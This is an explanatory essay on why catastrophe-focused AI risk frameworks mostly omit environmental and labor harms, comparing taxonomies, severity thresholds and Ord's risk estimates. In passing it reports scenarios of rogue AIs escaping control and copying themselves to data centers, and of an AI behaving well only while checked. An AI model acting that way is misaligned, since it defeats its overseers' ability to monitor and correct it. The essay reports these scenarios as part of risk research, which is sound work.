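# Environmental and labor harms in AI risk schemes focused on catastrophe

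## The harms in question and what counts as a catastrophe

Building and running artificial intelligence takes electricity, water, minerals and a lot of badly paid labor, and the finished systems change or replace other people's work. Harm taxonomies, which are organized lists of the ways a technology can hurt people or the environment, usually include these effects. Catastrophe-focused schemes cover only the AI risks that could cause mass death, very large losses or the end of human control. They include academic overviews, AI companies' safety policies and several laws. Most of them leave out environmental and labor harms, or include them only as steps toward something worse. Whether this is justified depends partly on facts about the harms and partly on the meaning of "catastrophe", a word that authors apply to anything from 51 casualties to human extinction.

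### Four harms in the life of a model

The environmental footprint of an AI system is the energy, water and materials used to build and run it, and the carbon emitted in the process. It starts long before anyone trains a model. Mining for lithium, cobalt and rare earths depletes and pollutes water and destroys habitats, and chip factories use millions of litres of ultrapure water a day, according to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026). Hardware and buildings may account for roughly 30 to 50 percent of a system's lifetime carbon emissions, though that range is uncertain.

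*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) divides the AI life cycle into seven phases, from chip manufacture to disposal, and compiles other researchers' estimates without new measurements. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training BLOOM, an open model of nearly the same size, used 433 megawatt-hours and emitted 24.7 tonnes. The two estimates used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but training GPT-3 emitted more than seven times as much carbon per megawatt-hour as training BLOOM. The main reason is that BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. The developers of several recent frontier models have not published these figures.

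A model also uses energy every time it produces an answer. Bahi and colleagues conclude that over a model's working life, this use, called inference, can match or exceed the energy used in training. AI agents call a model many times to finish one task, which can take ten, a hundred or more times the energy of a single answer. Training and inference also use water. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* estimates that training one large model can take over 5 million litres of fresh water, and that every 10 to 50 responses take about half a litre. At those rates, inference would have used more water than training after 100 to 500 million responses, which a chatbot with a hundred million daily users would produce within a week.

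The exploitation of data workers happens around training. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) classes annotators' working conditions as a risk of training rather than of operation. Companies or their contractors pay data workers to label, rate, write or filter the material for training and testing AI models. Some of this work comes early, when people label images or remove unwanted text. More of it comes in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained model to its purpose. Workers then write sample answers, or compare a model's answers and mark the better one. "Exploitation" here covers low pay, insecure contracts, and long exposure to violent or sexual material without adequate support. It is easy to overlook because the work is over before customers see the product.

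The other two harms arise when businesses use AI models. Job displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does the tasks. Worse job quality affects people who keep their jobs on poorer terms, such as a translator who now corrects machine output at a lower rate, or a call-center employee who must follow a pace and script set by software. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large database of AI risks, groups the two under a heading that covers automated jobs, lower job quality and "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". This definition concerns the effects of widespread AI use, so it doesn't fit much of the harm to data workers, which occurs before anyone uses the model, even though the quoted phrase could describe their situation.

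The four harms differ in whether they depend on what a model can do. A model's footprint and the treatment of the people who prepared its data depend on how its developers made it and how they run it, so even a useless model can have a large footprint. Job displacement does depend on what the model can do, because if it cannot do the work, nobody loses the job, or not for long. Many catastrophe-focused schemes also start from what models can do.

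### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm above some very high level of deaths or damage. This level is called the severity threshold, and each document sets its own. A scheme counts only harms that reach its threshold.

California set a low threshold for catastrophe in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which it enacted in September 2025 to cover developers of the most powerful models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's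 control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks, used a far higher threshold for catastrophe. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

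An older definition comes from the study of disasters in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book of essays from the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the book's page, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. The page leaves disasters between those sizes unclassified.

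An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would have a death toll 200 times California's threshold. It would fall well short of the expert survey's threshold, and Bostrom and Ćirković say explicitly that 10,000 deaths is too few. The three also differ in their ratio of dollars to people harmed, which is $20 million per casualty in SB 53, $1 million per death in the 2008 definition and $100,000 per death in the survey. None of the authors meant these ratios as exchange rates, but a lower ratio makes it easier for a mostly financial harm to qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors in their scale may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

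Some definitions do not require deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, spreads widely and still allows recovery. A tenth is about 800 million people, the highest number among the definitions covered here, but those people need only be affected. The chapter's examples include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies.

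Whether humanity can recover also determines whether a catastrophe is existential. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, and most writers would agree. The Black Death killed between 5 and 14 percent of all people alive, but humanity recovered, so it was a catastrophe but not an existential one. A world government that oppressed everyone and could never be removed would be an existential catastrophe even if it had killed very few people while taking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization, and people's meaningful control over their future, and rejects the death toll as a sufficient measure.

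Environmental and labor harms can count as existential without killing anyone, but only if they are permanent. Anyone who calls job losses existential would have to show this, which is hard to do for an economy.

### Harms that make a catastrophe more likely

A harm too small or too slow to be a catastrophe may still make one more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the usual version of this idea in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Ord defines an existential risk as a threat, such as an asteroid, that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor makes such destruction more likely but need not cause it directly. Ord suggests looking for risk factors among things that put humanity under stress or impair its ability to make good decisions.

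The measurement is simple in principle. Take the total existential risk over the next century. Imagine removing the factor entirely, and estimate the total again. The difference is the factor's size:

size of factor = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if the factor were gone)

Ord's example is war between great powers. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about the book, Ord guesses that a guarantee against such wars would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is between one and two percentage points, far more than the risk from asteroids. Someone who works on preventing war may therefore do more to prevent extinction than someone who tracks asteroids, even if a war would leave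 plenty of survivors. The sizes of risk factors measured this way do not add up to the total risk, because the factors overlap and removing one reduces the effect of removing the next.

Ord thinks climate change is probably a risk factor too, adding very roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point of risk. This is mainly because governments and capable people spend effort and goodwill on the climate, leaving less of both for other dangers. Ord doubts scenarios where two separate disasters strike together. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. A risk factor has a large effect mainly when it raises a risk that is already large.

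Ord points out in the interview that almost any social problem puts some stress on humanity, so almost any cause can claim to reduce existential risk, and people may use the concept to justify what they wanted to work on anyway. It is easy to call unemployment or carbon emissions a risk factor. The claim becomes interesting when someone names the larger risk that the harm increases, explains how, and estimates at least roughly by how much.

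### Sorting by harm or by cause

A list of risks can group them by harm, such as the loss of privacy, jobs or clean water, or by cause. The overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, groups them under four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs.

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and classified them in two ways. Their Domain Taxonomy groups the risks by effect into seven areas, one of which is "Socioeconomic & environmental harm". Their Causal Taxonomy groups them by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. It has no environmental category, so a data center's emissions are grouped with any other human decision that has the same timing and intent.

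It is unclear whether environmental harm counts as intentional. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". A company that builds a gas-powered data center expects the emissions, so they seem intentional under that definition. Chin, however, labels environmental risk unintentional. Both classifications are defensible, and the disagreement suggests that categories made for attacks and accidents fit a known by-product poorly.

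In practice, schemes also mix the two methods. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that some headings in the Domain Taxonomy are causes, such as failures and limitations of AI systems, and proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for their sources. Grey and Segerie sort by cause, into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and "systemic" risks, which emerge as society comes to depend on AI. Mass unemployment has its own heading under systemic risks, but the chapter has no heading for the environment or data work.

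Chin shows most clearly why the choice matters, by writing out each risk as a chain from hazard to event to consequence. For biological and chemical weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous abilities. For environmental risk, which Chin includes among six catastrophic risks, the hazard is an energy-intensive data center, and Chin notes that this is unrelated to the model's abilities. A company that looks for danger by testing its models' abilities would therefore miss the environmental harm, however large the emissions grew, and never assess how serious it is. Job displacement appears in the middle of a chain, where AI takes over human labor, and the consequence at the end is that people lose their autonomy. A list of harms would have counted job loss as a harm in itself.

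A scheme may therefore omit a harm because its authors judged it not severe enough, or merely because of how they arranged their headings. To tell which, it helps to ask which of the four harms the scheme leaves out, what reason its authors give, if any, and whether that reason holds. If they say a harm is too small, there should be figures to compare with their own threshold. If they say other laws or agencies deal with it, those laws or agencies should exist and actually do so. The risks the scheme includes should pass the same test.

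## Language model taxonomies that list these harms

Many lists of AI risks include environmental and labor harms, but less consistently than one might expect, which makes it harder to fault catastrophe-focused schemes for leaving them out. The most cited taxonomy of harms from language models has entries for the environment and for jobs, but it covers a model in use and excludes most of what happens earlier, including the work of the people who prepare its data. In the largest collection of AI risk frameworks, each kind of harm appears in fewer than half of the frameworks.

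### Observed and anticipated harms

Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks from language models into six areas. Five concern what a model writes and how people use it: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, and the ways a humanlike chatbot can mislead its users. The sixth, "Automation, access, and environmental harms", covers wider effects on the economy and the environment. The authors concede that many of these harms are more abstract and indirect than the others, and hard to forecast because they depend on commercial and social conditions, but add that this "does not make them any less pressing".

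Each risk also has a status. "Observed" means that the problem is well documented and already needs a mitigation strategy. "Anticipated" means that researchers still have to establish how likely it is and when it would be a significant concern. The sixth area has four entries:

- Environmental harm from operating language models: observed.
- Unequal access to the benefits, because people lack hardware, software or skills: observed.
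- Greater inequality and worse jobs: anticipated.
- Damage to creative work, when a model imitates artists closely enough to replace them without breaching copyright: anticipated.

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" do not measure severity, so readers cannot tell from this list whether a harm would reach a catastrophe threshold.

For environmental harms, the label "observed" also overstates the evidence the authors had. They correctly list electricity use, carbon emissions and the use of fresh water for cooling, but they had no measurements of a language model in widespread use, and they say that robust data was lacking. They relied on statements by two companies about machine learning in general. Amazon Web Services put inference at 90 percent of the machine learning demand in its cloud, and Nvidia put it at 80 to 90 percent of the total workload. From this they inferred that running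 language models would probably take more energy than training them, which later estimates have made more plausible.

They leave open how much environmental harm is acceptable, but they mention weighing a model's benefits against the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They also doubt that efficiency alone will help, because if training becomes cheaper, developers may train larger models and use as much energy as before, or more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

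Weidinger and colleagues drew on official US job forecasts that pointed both ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected fewer customer service workers by 2029, as companies automated more of the work, but rapidly growing demand for translators despite better translation software. The researchers judged the risk of widespread unemployment to be relatively low in the short to medium term. They worried more about the quality of the new jobs, with few well-paid posts in research and development and many badly paid ones checking a model's output. This could increase inequality, and political polarization with it, even if total employment held up. Their example for job quality was warehouse robots, which had removed some dangers and dull tasks but left some workers with a faster pace, tighter control and less human contact.

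All this dates from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so "anticipated" reflects what anyone could have known then.

### What happens before a model goes into use

Weidinger and colleagues limit their taxonomy to harms from operating a language model. They say this excludes the working conditions of data annotators, the ethics of the hardware supply chain, and the environmental harm from training, which they mention only briefly. They give no reason for this limit and are not quite consistent about it, since their introduction to the sixth area includes training among the sources of environmental harm.

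The limit matters most for the environment, because in 2021 the best evidence concerned training. The authors cite a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender and colleagues, on the environmental harm of training large models. They also cite the second paper on how fairly the benefits and risks of language models are distributed across the world. They therefore call environmental harm well documented but set aside most of the evidence for it.

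Data workers get less attention. The statement of scope lists them, under the name "ghost workers", as a subject the authors do not discuss, and none of the 21 risks concerns them. The closest match is a warning about badly paid jobs checking a model's output, but it is about future employees of companies that use AI, not the people who had already labeled the training data.

Weidinger and colleagues limit their taxonomy too, excluding risks that depend on capabilities several years away or require superintelligence. They note that the literature on existential risk and AI safety addresses some of these. Catastrophe-focused schemes could likewise cite others' research on carbon emissions.

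Later lists filled part of the gap, and seem to have added data workers within about two years of the 2021 paper. Slattery and colleagues recorded whether each framework in their Repository includes risks that arise before deployment. They found none in the 2021 taxonomy or in a shorter version that Weidinger's group published in 2022, but they found some in two works from 2023: *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, again by Weidinger and others, and *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. Those risks do not necessarily concern labor, but Slattery and colleagues cite both works, together with a 2023 report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, for the claim that generative AI companies have exploited refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes as crowdworkers.

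The Repository has no separate category for them. Slattery and colleagues put crowdworkers under "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", as an example of workers who accept lower pay and worse conditions because they fear that AI will replace them. The example fits poorly, because a refugee who labels images for very little money probably does so for lack of other work, and would be in much the same position if the finished model threatened nobody's job. It is also easy to miss, because it is in a long supplementary note. The short definition of the category on the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, does not mention data work. Slattery and colleagues recommend their categories as a checklist for design reviews, but a company could complete that checklist without considering who labeled its data.

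In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, a list of risks from the technology. Slattery and colleagues coded it as covering environmental harm as well as cyberattacks and weapons, but not inequality or job quality.

### How often frameworks include them

The claim that lists of AI harms "routinely" include environmental and labor harms can be checked against the 2026 version of the Repository. Slattery and colleagues divided its 1,725 risks into 24 types, of which these are a selection:

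| Type of risk | Share of frameworks that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Inequality and job quality | 44% | 4% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

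"Often" would be fairer than "routinely". The typical framework covers only 8 of the 24 types of risk, so a type that appears in 38 or 44 percent of frameworks is slightly more common than average. Inequality and job quality rank seventh, and environmental harm ninth. Each makes up about 4 percent of all the risks, the same share it would have if the risks were divided equally among the 24 types. Of the 72 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues could classify this way, 18 include both types and 32 include neither.

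The 44 percent figure for jobs is probably too high for the purpose here, because a single mention of inequality is enough for a framework to count, even if it doesn't mention lost jobs. However, Slattery and colleagues left out documents that deal with only one type of risk, so specialist research on AI's energy use is not counted. They also did not record how severe or likely each risk is.

A much higher share of frameworks, 77 percent, mention something in the Repository's broad domain of "Socioeconomic & environmental harms". Slattery and colleagues hope that their review will discourage new taxonomies from repeating this domain. But the figure is misleading because the domain also includes the concentration of power, competition between AI developers and failures of governance, which are standard subjects for people worried about catastrophe. The overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks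 and colleagues counts toward the 77 percent because it covers those three subjects, though it has no entry for the environment or for jobs.

In the Repository, frameworks that cover weapons are about as likely as the others to cover environmental harm. Of the 43 frameworks that cover cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 16 (37 percent) also cover environmental harm, compared with 11 of the other 29 (38 percent). Inequality and job quality are more common in the frameworks that cover weapons, probably because those frameworks tend to be longer and cover more topics. If a focus on severe harms leads schemes to omit the environment, it does so in those that set out to cover only catastrophes, and not in general lists that include weapons.

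Language model taxonomies are not much more thorough on these harms than the other frameworks. Among the 20 most cited frameworks in the Repository, ten are about language models or generative AI, judging by their titles. Five of these cover environmental harm and five cover inequality and job quality. In both cases, three of the five are by Weidinger's group, so two of the other seven frameworks cover each harm. Four of the ten cover neither. The format of one of these, *SafetyBench* (2023), may explain the omission. It is a set of multiple-choice questions for testing a model's safety. A model's answers cannot measure its electricity use or the wages of the people who labeled its data, so a list built around such tests will omit both harms, whatever its authors think of them.

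The same group also influenced the categories themselves. Slattery and colleagues built their domains by trying to fit every risk into Weidinger's 2022 version and adding categories for those that did not fit. Weidinger's version already included environmental and socioeconomic harms. The most common risks that did not fit were unsafe or failing AI systems, security vulnerabilities, competition between developers and weak governance. Other researchers then used these domains, including Saeri and colleagues in their expert survey. Several recent studies have a heading for environmental harm partly because they took it from the same few papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

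Slattery and colleagues also recorded what the frameworks identify as the cause of each harm. Of the entries on environmental harm, 46 percent attribute it to the AI system and 29 percent to people. Only 10 percent treat the harm as intentional, while 67 percent treat it as unintentional. Describing a data center's emissions as an unintended effect of an AI system makes it harder to see that a company decided where to build and what electricity to buy.

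### Omissions that have nothing to do with extinction

Developers mention these harms far less often than researchers do. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined about 460,000 model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. The cards came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the standard template. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract and classify the risks in the rest, and found 37,401 mentions. Environmental harm made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the mentions, and so did inequality and job quality. In the research frameworks in an earlier version of the Repository, each made up about 3 percent of the risks.

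Developers mostly wrote about bias and tasks their models do badly, both of which they encounter when building and testing a model. The study may understate how often they reported environmental harms, because Rao and colleagues searched for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias, misuse and safety, and would have missed emissions reported under a separate heading. Still, fear of extinction probably doesn't explain the omission, since fewer than 1 percent of the risks on these cards concerned AI pursuing its own goals.

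The same study compared both groups with the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI. Socioeconomic and environmental harms together made up 4 percent of the incidents, but 18 percent of the risks in research frameworks. These harms build up slowly and are hard to trace, so they rarely make the news, and Rao and colleagues do not conclude from the gap that researchers worry too much. An incident database records events, so it misses harms such as a year of higher emissions. Any scheme that counts only single incidents, as California's SB 53 does, has the same problem.

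*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) applied the Repository's categories to the reports of AI committees in 18 US states. Eight reports (44 percent) mentioned inequality or job quality, close to the share in the research literature. This is unsurprising, since several states had set up their committees partly to prepare workers for AI. Three reports (about 16 percent) mentioned environmental harm, compared with 38 percent of the literature. Migineishvili and colleagues write that the reports "scarcely mentioned" this harm, although many praised AI's potential to help with climate and sustainability goals. With only 18 reports, the difference from the literature on environmental harm could be chance, and it was not significant in the paper's own test.

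Migineishvili and colleagues also find that the reports overlook the low-wage workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label and curate training data. They base this finding on their reading of the reports, not on a count, because the categories they borrowed don't include data work. The mix of contributors may be one cause. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups, and across the states few committees heard from labor organizations.

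Concern about catastrophe cannot explain these gaps, because the state committees neglected catastrophic risks at least as much as environmental ones. None of their 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Only about 16 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the literature, a statistically significant difference.

The Indian taxonomy *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to treating extinction and job loss alike. It classifies risks from AI in India's digital public goods, which are shared public systems such as the national identity and payment networks. Its list is built from documented cases, so far mostly in education and lending, and excludes risks that "remain speculative" in India's current use of AI. The excluded risks include a superintelligence that escapes human control and economy-wide job losses. The paper's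 reason for excluding job losses is that economists' models project them but nobody can yet verify them in present systems.

The rule is reasonable for a list of documented harms, and it doesn't favor either side of the argument about extinction. But Aggarwal and colleagues apply it loosely, excluding the projection for the whole economy while keeping local cases, even where the harm is still only a threat. Their table of risks has an entry for inequality and unemployment, which describes AI tools as a threat to repetitive jobs in information technology, and another for AI's energy use, emissions, water use and electronic waste. The table also includes reports from artists in Bengaluru of fewer projects, lower fees, and offers of work training the AI models they compete with.

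Under their second test, a harm is a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it. Labor market disruption fails this test because no technical change would solve it alone. They set it aside as a systemic risk, while remarking that such risks include "some of the most existential threats posed by AI". They do not work through the other harms in this way. Part of the environmental footprint should pass, since a more efficient model uses less electricity, but the treatment of data workers should fail, since a new version of a model does not raise the pay of the people who labeled data for the old one.

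## An overview of catastrophic AI risks that has no place for the environment

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) explain to a general audience how AI could cause a large-scale disaster. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They discuss mass unemployment at some length and mention climate change several times, but they never count AI's own energy use, emissions or water use as a risk, and they give no reason for leaving them out.

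Their four sources of catastrophe are:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to do large-scale harm, for example to design a pathogen or to make a dictatorship permanent.
- AI race: competition pushes armies and companies to deploy AI unsafely or to hand decisions over to it.
- Organizational risks: accidents at the organizations that develop and deploy AI, such as the leak of a dangerous model, which a weak safety culture makes more likely.
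- Rogue AIs: systems more intelligent than people pursue goals that nobody wanted, and people cannot stop them.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also assigns each source of risk a type of cause: intentional for malicious use, "environmental/structural" for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks and internal for rogue AIs. "Environmental" here refers to the conditions in which a developer operates, not to ecology, and the paper later uses the phrase "environmental competitive pressures". For example, a company that would like to test its model for another six months might release it now because a rival is about to release one.

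### What the full text covers

Electricity and water appear in the overview mainly as services that an attacker could cut off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Russian cyberattack in 2015 that left more than 200,000 Ukrainians without power for several hours, and they warn that AI could make attacks on power grids and water systems worse. They discuss data centers as infrastructure that few people control and as places where a rogue AI could keep copies of itself. They note that the computing needed for the most advanced models is growing exponentially, but they do not mention the electricity the chips use. They regard this growth as useful because few organizations can afford that many chips, and governments could track the chips much as they track uranium.

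*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares the automation of weapons to climate change. Each army may automate its weapons although everyone would be safer if none did, just as companies and individuals may put profit and convenience ahead of limiting the harm their emissions do. The paper uses Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests to illustrate how an AI might behave well only while someone is checking. Many of its other historical examples involve pollution or industrial injury, including asbestos and the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training.

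One of these examples could easily have led to an entry on the environment. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" cites CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, to show that it can take decades to discover a technology's flaws. Chin uses the same chemicals as a precedent for AI's environmental harm, because in both cases the damage reaches people who had no part in making or selling the product.

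The overview doesn't mention data workers. The closest it comes is a proposal that companies document how they collected each dataset. It also describes an accident at OpenAI, in which a coding error reversed the reward in a training run and the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. For this it cites OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The title indicates that people were rating the model's text, but the overview leaves them out.

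"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives far more attention to mass unemployment, which it discusses as part of the AI race. It argues that a company that keeps its human staff while its rivals automate will lose business to them, as a clothing maker would have if it kept using manual looms while others industrialized. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but an AI agent with human-level abilities could by definition do everything a person can, and it could also work around the clock and run as many copies in parallel. Many people would lose their jobs, and inequality could grow until they depended on the owners of the AI systems.

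The authors then say they expect trouble even if society provides for everyone who is out of work. People who have handed over nearly all intellectual and physical work to AI would have little reason to learn anything, and eventually nobody would understand how civilization runs. The authors call this enfeeblement, and a later theory of how humans could lose their influence develops the idea much further. They treat the loss of control as the catastrophe and lost income as a stage on the way to it. Accordingly, their recommendations for the AI race include safety regulation, human oversight and international agreements, but no income support or retraining.

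"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also briefly mentions unemployment under malicious use, where it suggests that some people whose livelihoods AI has destroyed may want to retaliate. It cites no evidence that losing a job makes such attacks more likely, and it is odd to present the main victims of automation as a threat to everyone else.

### Where a data center's emissions could go

A scheme that sorts risks by cause may seem to have no room for environmental harm. One way to test this is to check which of the four sources, if any, covers the emissions from a data center that runs on gas-fired electricity.

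Emissions from powering AI are not malicious use, because the data centers' owners expect them but do not want them. They are not a rogue AI problem either, since the power station emits the same amount whether or not the developer controls the model. A rogue AI might build data centers to gain computing power, but the emissions would then be a minor worry. Organizational risks are a little closer, but the overview uses that category for accidents, and these emissions are part of normal operation.

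Environmental harm fits quite well under the AI race. A company that waits for cleaner electricity falls behind a rival that burns gas today, and other people live with the pollution. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" introduces the corporate race with the warning that those who gain most from economic activity may disregard harm to others, and it uses carbon emissions as an example of a choice that is rational for each company and disastrous for all. The category also covers harm from models that work safely, since it includes job losses, and a model that does a clerk's work perfectly safely still puts the clerk out of work. Low pay for data workers could go under the same heading, as a way for competing companies to save money.

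Sorting risks by cause therefore made it easy, though not necessary, to omit the environment. An author listing causes thinks about who might do something dangerous, and can miss the by-products of ordinary business, such as damage to air and water, that an author listing harms would eventually consider. The slowness of environmental harm cannot explain the omission, because enfeeblement is gradual too. Most likely, the environment was left out because "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is about how powerful AIs could cause catastrophes, and a data center's emissions, unlike mass unemployment, do not depend on AI being powerful.

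Chin shows that a catastrophe-focused scheme can include environmental harms, but not that it should. Chin included environmental risk partly because more people now regard it as a credible catastrophic threat. Chin's examples of catastrophic harm are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, but the causal chain that starts with data centers ends at "environmental harm", and Chin does not estimate how severe or likely that harm is.

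### What the authors say about present harms

The paper also covers smaller harms. Its discussion of how risks are connected includes four problems that already do damage and that AI could make much worse: the concentration of power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation. Each could lead to an existential catastrophe; cyberattacks, for instance, could make war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "it does not make practical sense to ignore other risks", because people who ignore ongoing harms come to accept them as normal and may "drift into danger". They want broad social measures as well as technical research on controlling AI.

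The frequently asked questions in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" address the worry that focusing on catastrophe will draw attention away from today's urgent risks. Critics raised the same worry about the 2023 statement on extinction from the authors' organization. The authors reply that society can work on both, as it does with different diseases, or with climate change and nuclear war. They add that the two are connected, so work on either helps with the other. For example, they say AI that mostly benefits the wealthy can deepen extreme inequality now, and mass surveillance could later make a dictatorship permanent.

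The two replies have different consequences for the harms the paper leaves out. If society can do both, data workers' pay matters in its own right and someone should address it, though not necessarily in this paper. If a present harm matters because it could grow into a catastrophe, a harm that could not do so is excluded. That may be fair for data work, but the authors never considered whether emissions could lead to catastrophe, although climate change is at least as familiar a path to global disaster as unemployment.

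### The size of the stakes

A more general argument for concentrating on the worst outcomes comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. The reasoning is a multiplication:

value of an action = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value of what the catastrophe would destroy

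If the loss from a catastrophe includes all future generations, it is so large that even a tiny probability of it can outweigh almost any present harm. Bostrom's rule, called maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, emissions and wages matter only to the extent that they change that probability.

Ord would rather not rest the case on tiny probabilities. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord calls talk of 1 in 10^20 chances "fairly nerdy" and unnecessary, since the actual risks are large enough to worry anyone. These are some of the estimates from *The Precipice* for the next 100 years:

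| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord also rates other extreme environmental damage about as threatening as climate change, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

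Ord's figure for AI is the product of two guesses, a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Ord expected to show fairly easily that the existential risk from climate change was very small, but this turned out to be harder. Research seems to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect that evaporates the oceans, but scientists are less sure about a milder version with some 40°C of warming. Ord describes all the numbers as subjective and accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Ord also assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers, and would put the total risk at one in three instead of one in six if it mostly kept ignoring them.

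Taken at face value, estimates of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI and a one in a thousand chance from climate change make AI 100 times as dangerous. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would be 800 million from AI and 8 million from climate change. On these estimates, even a person who cares nothing about distant generations would have reason to worry more about extinction from AI.

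The gap has probably widened since 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range scientists had considered, and a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, compared with an earlier range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. A commenter on the forum version, however, was worried by a long stretch of unprecedented heat and thought "mixed" might be a better summary for climate.

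Ord also called the picture for AI mixed and gave no new number. But the first guess, 50 percent, now looks low. In 2024 Ord thought language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. At the end of 2026, such a leveling off seems much less likely. Raising the first guess to 90 percent and keeping the second would give 18 percent.

Even so, these estimates justify less than they seem to, because they count only existential catastrophes. According to AlterNet, Ord accepts that environmental threats could kill billions of people without ending humanity's prospects, and that such disasters are probably far more likely than extinction. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues also covers catastrophes from which humanity would recover, and Ord's factor of 100 does not apply to those. Some environmental harms are also long-lasting. The book-length report *Climate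 change and longtermism* puts the most likely rise in sea level at 75 centimeters this century and 10 meters over 10,000 years. Yet it singles out extinction, societal collapse and similar outcomes as especially important to avoid.

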